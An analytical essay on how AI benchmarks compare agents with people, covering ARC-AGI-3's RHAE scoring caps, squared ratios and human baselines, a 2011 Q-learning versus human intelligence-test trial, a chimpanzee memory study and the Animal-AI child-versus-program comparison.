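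### How the two caps work

RHAE has one cap for each level and another for each game. The level cap stops a single shortcut from dominating the result, but the foundation's paper gives it in two forms. According to the text, a level scores at most 115%. The printed formula limits the ratio first and then squares it:

min(1.15, h/a)²

This would let a level score up to 132%.

The 115% limit is almost certainly the one in use. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* squares the ratio first and then limits the result to 1.15. The release notes in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Quickstart* (2026) also describe the change as raising the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%. Zeng and colleagues write the rule in the same order:

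min(1.15, (h/a)²)

Under this rule, an agent that uses about 7% fewer actions than the baseline gets the maximum score. If the baseline is 100 actions, an agent that takes 93 gets the same score as one that takes 20.

The difference between the two versions can be large. Suppose an agent uses half as many actions as the human baseline on each of the first four levels of a five-level game, and twice as many on the last. With the cap at 115%, it scores (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15, or 85%. The printed formula would give it 96.5%. A scoring program based on the paper could therefore give results that don't match the official ones.

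The game cap prevents these bonuses from making up for unfinished levels. An agent that completes four of five levels can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. Without the cap, it could reach 76.7% by playing those four very efficiently.

### Whose performance counts as 100%

To set the baselines, the ARC Prize Foundation recruited 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. They received $115–140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved. After 20 minutes, staff asked them to finish the game they were playing, and after 30 minutes they had to stop.

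ARC Prize accepted a game only if at least two of its ten testers solved it fully, so many attempts failed even in the accepted games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players completed every level in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, across the 25 public games. All ten people who played one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved the hardest.

The foundation sets each level's baseline using only the people who completed it. It ranks them by number of actions and takes the middle player, or the one who used more actions of the middle two if the number of players is even. A score of 100% therefore represents a typical successful player, and the typical participant would score much less. In one public game, only two of 12 people reached the end. The one who used more actions sets the baseline for the last level, and the ten who didn't finish would score zero on it.

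This makes it easy to misread a score of 50% as half of human ability. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, so an agent with 50% would be slightly better than the average tester. A forum user, momom2, estimated the human average at 40–80% from the foundation's graphs and objected to its claim that people can solve 100% of the games while AI scored below 1%. The objection is justified, because the 100% refers to whether people can solve the games at all, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. But comparing 48% with less than 1% would still have shown a very large gap in March 2026.

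At launch, the benchmark used a stricter baseline, the second-best of the ten players, and capped each level's score at 100%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize switched to the median player and raised the cap on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

ARC Prize gave two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, an early choice that players had to make blindly could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by a very good run partly measured luck. Some players also beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still scored below 100%, because the old cap gave them no extra credit for beating it. In the five-level example above, the agent that was twice as efficient as people until the last level would have scored 75% under the old cap instead of 85%.

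Overall, the changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point. When two or three people finish a level, the middle player is also the second-best. If the old baseline was also set level by level, switching to the median therefore did not affect the last level, which counts most, in five of the 25 public games.

### Should the ratio be squared?

The ARC Prize Foundation squares the ratio of a person's actions to the agent's to penalise agents that solve levels by trying everything. It considered half credit too generous for an agent that takes twice as many actions as a person, and wanted a clearer difference between such an agent and one close to human level. It based the score on Success weighted by Path Length, a robot navigation measure that multiplies success by the ratio of the shortest route to the route the robot took, without squaring it.

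momom2 objects that squaring makes the score informative only near human level. This is true of weak agents. One that takes five times the human number of actions and one that takes ten times as many would score 20% and 10% without squaring, but score 4% and 1% with it. The second agent needs twice as many actions as the first, yet on a chart that runs from 0 to 100% they look almost the same. This mattered most at launch, when every leading model scored below 1% and readers could not tell whether a model had understood nothing or had solved some levels clumsily. Publishing the number of completed levels beside the score would have helped.

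Squaring can also change which agent wins, because it favours uneven performance. Suppose two agents play the last level of two equally long games, and the human baseline is 10 actions in both. Agent A takes 10 actions in one and 40 in the other, while agent B takes 15 in both. Without squaring, B leads with an average of 66.7% to A's 62.5%. Squaring puts A ahead, 53% to 44%, although nothing in the foundation's definition of intelligence implies that A is the better learner.

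Squaring also magnifies errors in the baseline. Suppose five people finish a level in 8, 9, 12, 16 and 30 actions, so the baseline is the median, 12. An agent that takes 18 actions scores 44%. If the person who took 16 actions had taken only 9, the baseline would drop to 9 and the agent would score 25%. Without squaring, the agent's score would fall from 67% to 50%. With so few people per level, differences of this size could arise by chance, though they should partly cancel out over many games.

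### Should only actions count?

Counting actions is a suitable measure when time spent thinking matters little and mistakes do serious damage. A chemist who spends a week on calculations to avoid one dangerous experiment has probably used the time well. Zeng and colleagues justify the measure similarly, citing the cost of real-world experiments.

A score that counts only moves made in the game favours agents that can try out moves in a simulation. In one level, Schema examined 2,496 positions in its own simulation before it found a 15-move plan, and only those 15 moves would count. People can also imagine moves, but not thousands of them. Schema did, however, need some understanding to write an accurate simulation.

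Comparing costs gives a very different result. According to ARC Prize, human testers received about $12.78 per game they attempted, before bonuses. GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on nearly every level in its maximum-effort run with its developer's adapter, but that run cost $17,332 for 55 games. This is about $315 per game, or about 25 times the payment to a human tester. This comparison also has problems, because the fee pays mainly for people's time. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

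The payments may also have affected the baseline. People earned $5 for finishing a game and nothing extra for using fewer actions, and the 20-minute limit gave them a reason to press buttons quickly instead of stopping to think. Language models were told only to win, so neither group knew how its actions would be scored. But a person can press a button in a fraction of a second, while a model has to generate a new response for each action. The foundation could measure how far the baseline overstates the number of actions people need by paying some testers a bonus for using fewer.

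Leading models usually either fail to understand a game or play it about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had predicted that they would need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that in one run an agent called SARBLOH completed 143 of the 183 public levels and earned the maximum on 62% of them, but its overall score was only 59.4%. The 40 unfinished levels probably account for much of what it lost. For such an agent, RHAE mostly measures how many levels it completes, and the cap on level scores hides how much more efficient it is than people on the levels it completes.

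### When people and a simple program tied

All these scores take human performance as their standard. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe wanted a scale that didn't depend on any species. In 2011, they and their colleagues tried a simplified version of their test on people and a program (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues, *Comparing humans and AI agents*, 2011).

The player moves between connected cells, which also contain two characters called Good and Evil. Both repeat the same sequence of moves, though they may start in different cells. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, so the player should try to be where Good is going next. Rewards range from −1 to 1, and random play averages zero.

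Each test had seven exercises, each with three to nine cells. The smallest exercise lasted 20 moves and the largest 80, and the whole test lasted 350. The participants were 20 doctoral students, researchers and teachers from a university department, aged between 20 and 50. Q-learning, a table-based program, took the same 20 tests.

People and the program received the same information through different interfaces. People saw coloured squares, and the program received a description of each cell's contents. The designers gave Good and Evil neutral symbols because a skull and crossbones would have revealed to people which was which. Neither people nor the program had advance information about how the characters moved.

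Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237. The difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.506) or for any single size of environment. With only 20 people, this doesn't prove that the two were equally good. The published statistics are compatible with anything from a human lead of about 0.05 to a Q-learning lead of about 0.09, but they rule out the large human lead that most people would expect.

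People and Q-learning both did worse when the characters followed more complex sequences, which is evidence that the test measured something consistently. The correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for Q-learning (−0.44) than for people (−0.26). Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suggest this may be because people carried what they had learned from one exercise to the next, while the program started afresh each time.

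The program also had advantages. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its two settings, each in 1,000 practice sessions, and kept the best, while the people had no practice. *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011) reports a questionnaire in which most participants said they didn't understand how the exercises worked until about halfway through. Before that they had mostly moved at random. They also found the sequences hard to memorise and the coloured cells distracting. Their average therefore includes a long period of working out what the task was, a problem Legg and Hutter had warned about in tests that communicate only through rewards.

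Neither group came close to the best possible play. In a separate run of 10,000 moves with eight cells, Insa Cabrera compared Q-learning with two fixed strategies. A rule that steps into Good's cell whenever it is adjacent averaged almost 0.5, and one given Good's next move in advance averaged about 0.83. Q-learning eventually reached about 0.63, but took a long time to overtake the first rule. The environments differed from the trial's, but the comparison suggests that 20 to 80 moves were too few for the program, and perhaps for the people, to show what they could learn.

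### Why the researchers blamed the test

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test wasn't general enough, not that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university researcher. Their main explanation was the choice of environments. Giving more weight to simple ones produces many short, repetitive patterns and almost no rich interaction. Good and Evil never react to the player, and little of what a player learns in one exercise helps with the next. People are good at building on earlier knowledge and dealing with others, but they had almost no opportunity to do either in the test.

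This reasoning is partly circular. Insa Cabrera states that people are clearly more intelligent than the algorithm and that no test is needed to establish this. If researchers reject every result that conflicts with what they already believe, their test can never correct a mistaken belief. But a new test has to be checked against something. If a thermometer gives the same reading for ice and boiling water, we know it is broken without using a second thermometer. For a test of general intelligence, the difference between a person and a small table of numbers is about as clear as a case can be. Closer cases, such as a person and a leading language model, are harder because there is no agreed answer to check the test against.

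A further conclusion was that a test may work within one kind of agent and still fail to put two kinds on the same scale. For example, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, report that people's scores on the C-test, which uses series of letters, correlated strongly with their scores on an IQ test. Yet fairly simple programs can do well on such tests. Skill at continuing a series is a useful sign of many other abilities in people, because they tend to go together, but a program can have that skill without the others. The same caution applies to the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, which ranked six kinds of program in the expected order but was never checked against people.

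### A chimpanzee against students

Unequal practice can distort comparisons with animals, as it did the Atari scores. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa gave the young chimpanzee Ayumu and a group of university students the same memory task. Five numbers appeared on a screen for about a fifth of a second and then turned into white squares, which the player had to touch in the order of the numbers they covered. Ayumu got about 80% right and the students about 40%.

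Ayumu had practised the task far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns trained two people on it and reported in 2009 that both became as accurate as Ayumu. Ayumu scored 200% of the human level when compared with the unpractised students, but about 100% when compared with the trained people. Two people are a very small sample, but their results are enough to show that the original gap was not caused by a fixed limit of human memory.

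### Children and machines in Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena for tests based on animal-cognition experiments. The player looks for coloured spheres that stand for food. In some tests, a sphere rolls out of sight behind a wall and the player has to remember where it went. In others, the player must take a detour around a barrier or use an object as a tool. Each test has a pass mark, and the usual score is the share of tests passed. This prevents one test from outweighing dozens of others, as Video Pinball could, but a player that narrowly misses the pass mark gets no credit for that test.

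A 2019 competition in the Animal-AI arena used 900 hidden tests in ten categories, and the best program passed about 44% of them. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues, compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 programs from the competition on a selection of the tests.

Children of every age did significantly better than the programs on most of the tests, and also beat the two best entries. The two groups did about equally well when they only had to find their way to food they could see, and both did badly with tools. The children were clearly ahead when they had to take a detour, work out where food must be by ruling out other places, or remember an object they could no longer see.

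The similar results in simple navigation make it less likely that the programs failed the harder tests just because they couldn't see or steer well enough. A single total could not have shown this. The 2011 trial had no such navigation control, so its low human scores could have come from the task, the interface or confusion about the rules. But the children tested in the arena had spent years among real objects that roll, fall and disappear behind other things, whereas most of the programs had learned everything from the simulation. The result therefore compares what the two groups could do at the time of the test, not how quickly they learn. No animals played in the arena, so they can only be compared indirectly, through experiments with real food and barriers.

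Matteo Mecattaf and colleagues later connected language models to the same arena in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024). The models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, received pictures of the arena and returned short scripts of movements. They completed some of the tasks without special training, but the children did better.

Those models are now far out of date, and leading models went from below 1% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3 within six months in 2026. The children's lead in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about today's models. Researchers could rerun the tests on newer models and compare the results with the children's existing scores, but these models may have seen descriptions of the tests during training. New tests of the same abilities would avoid this problem, but children would have to take them too.
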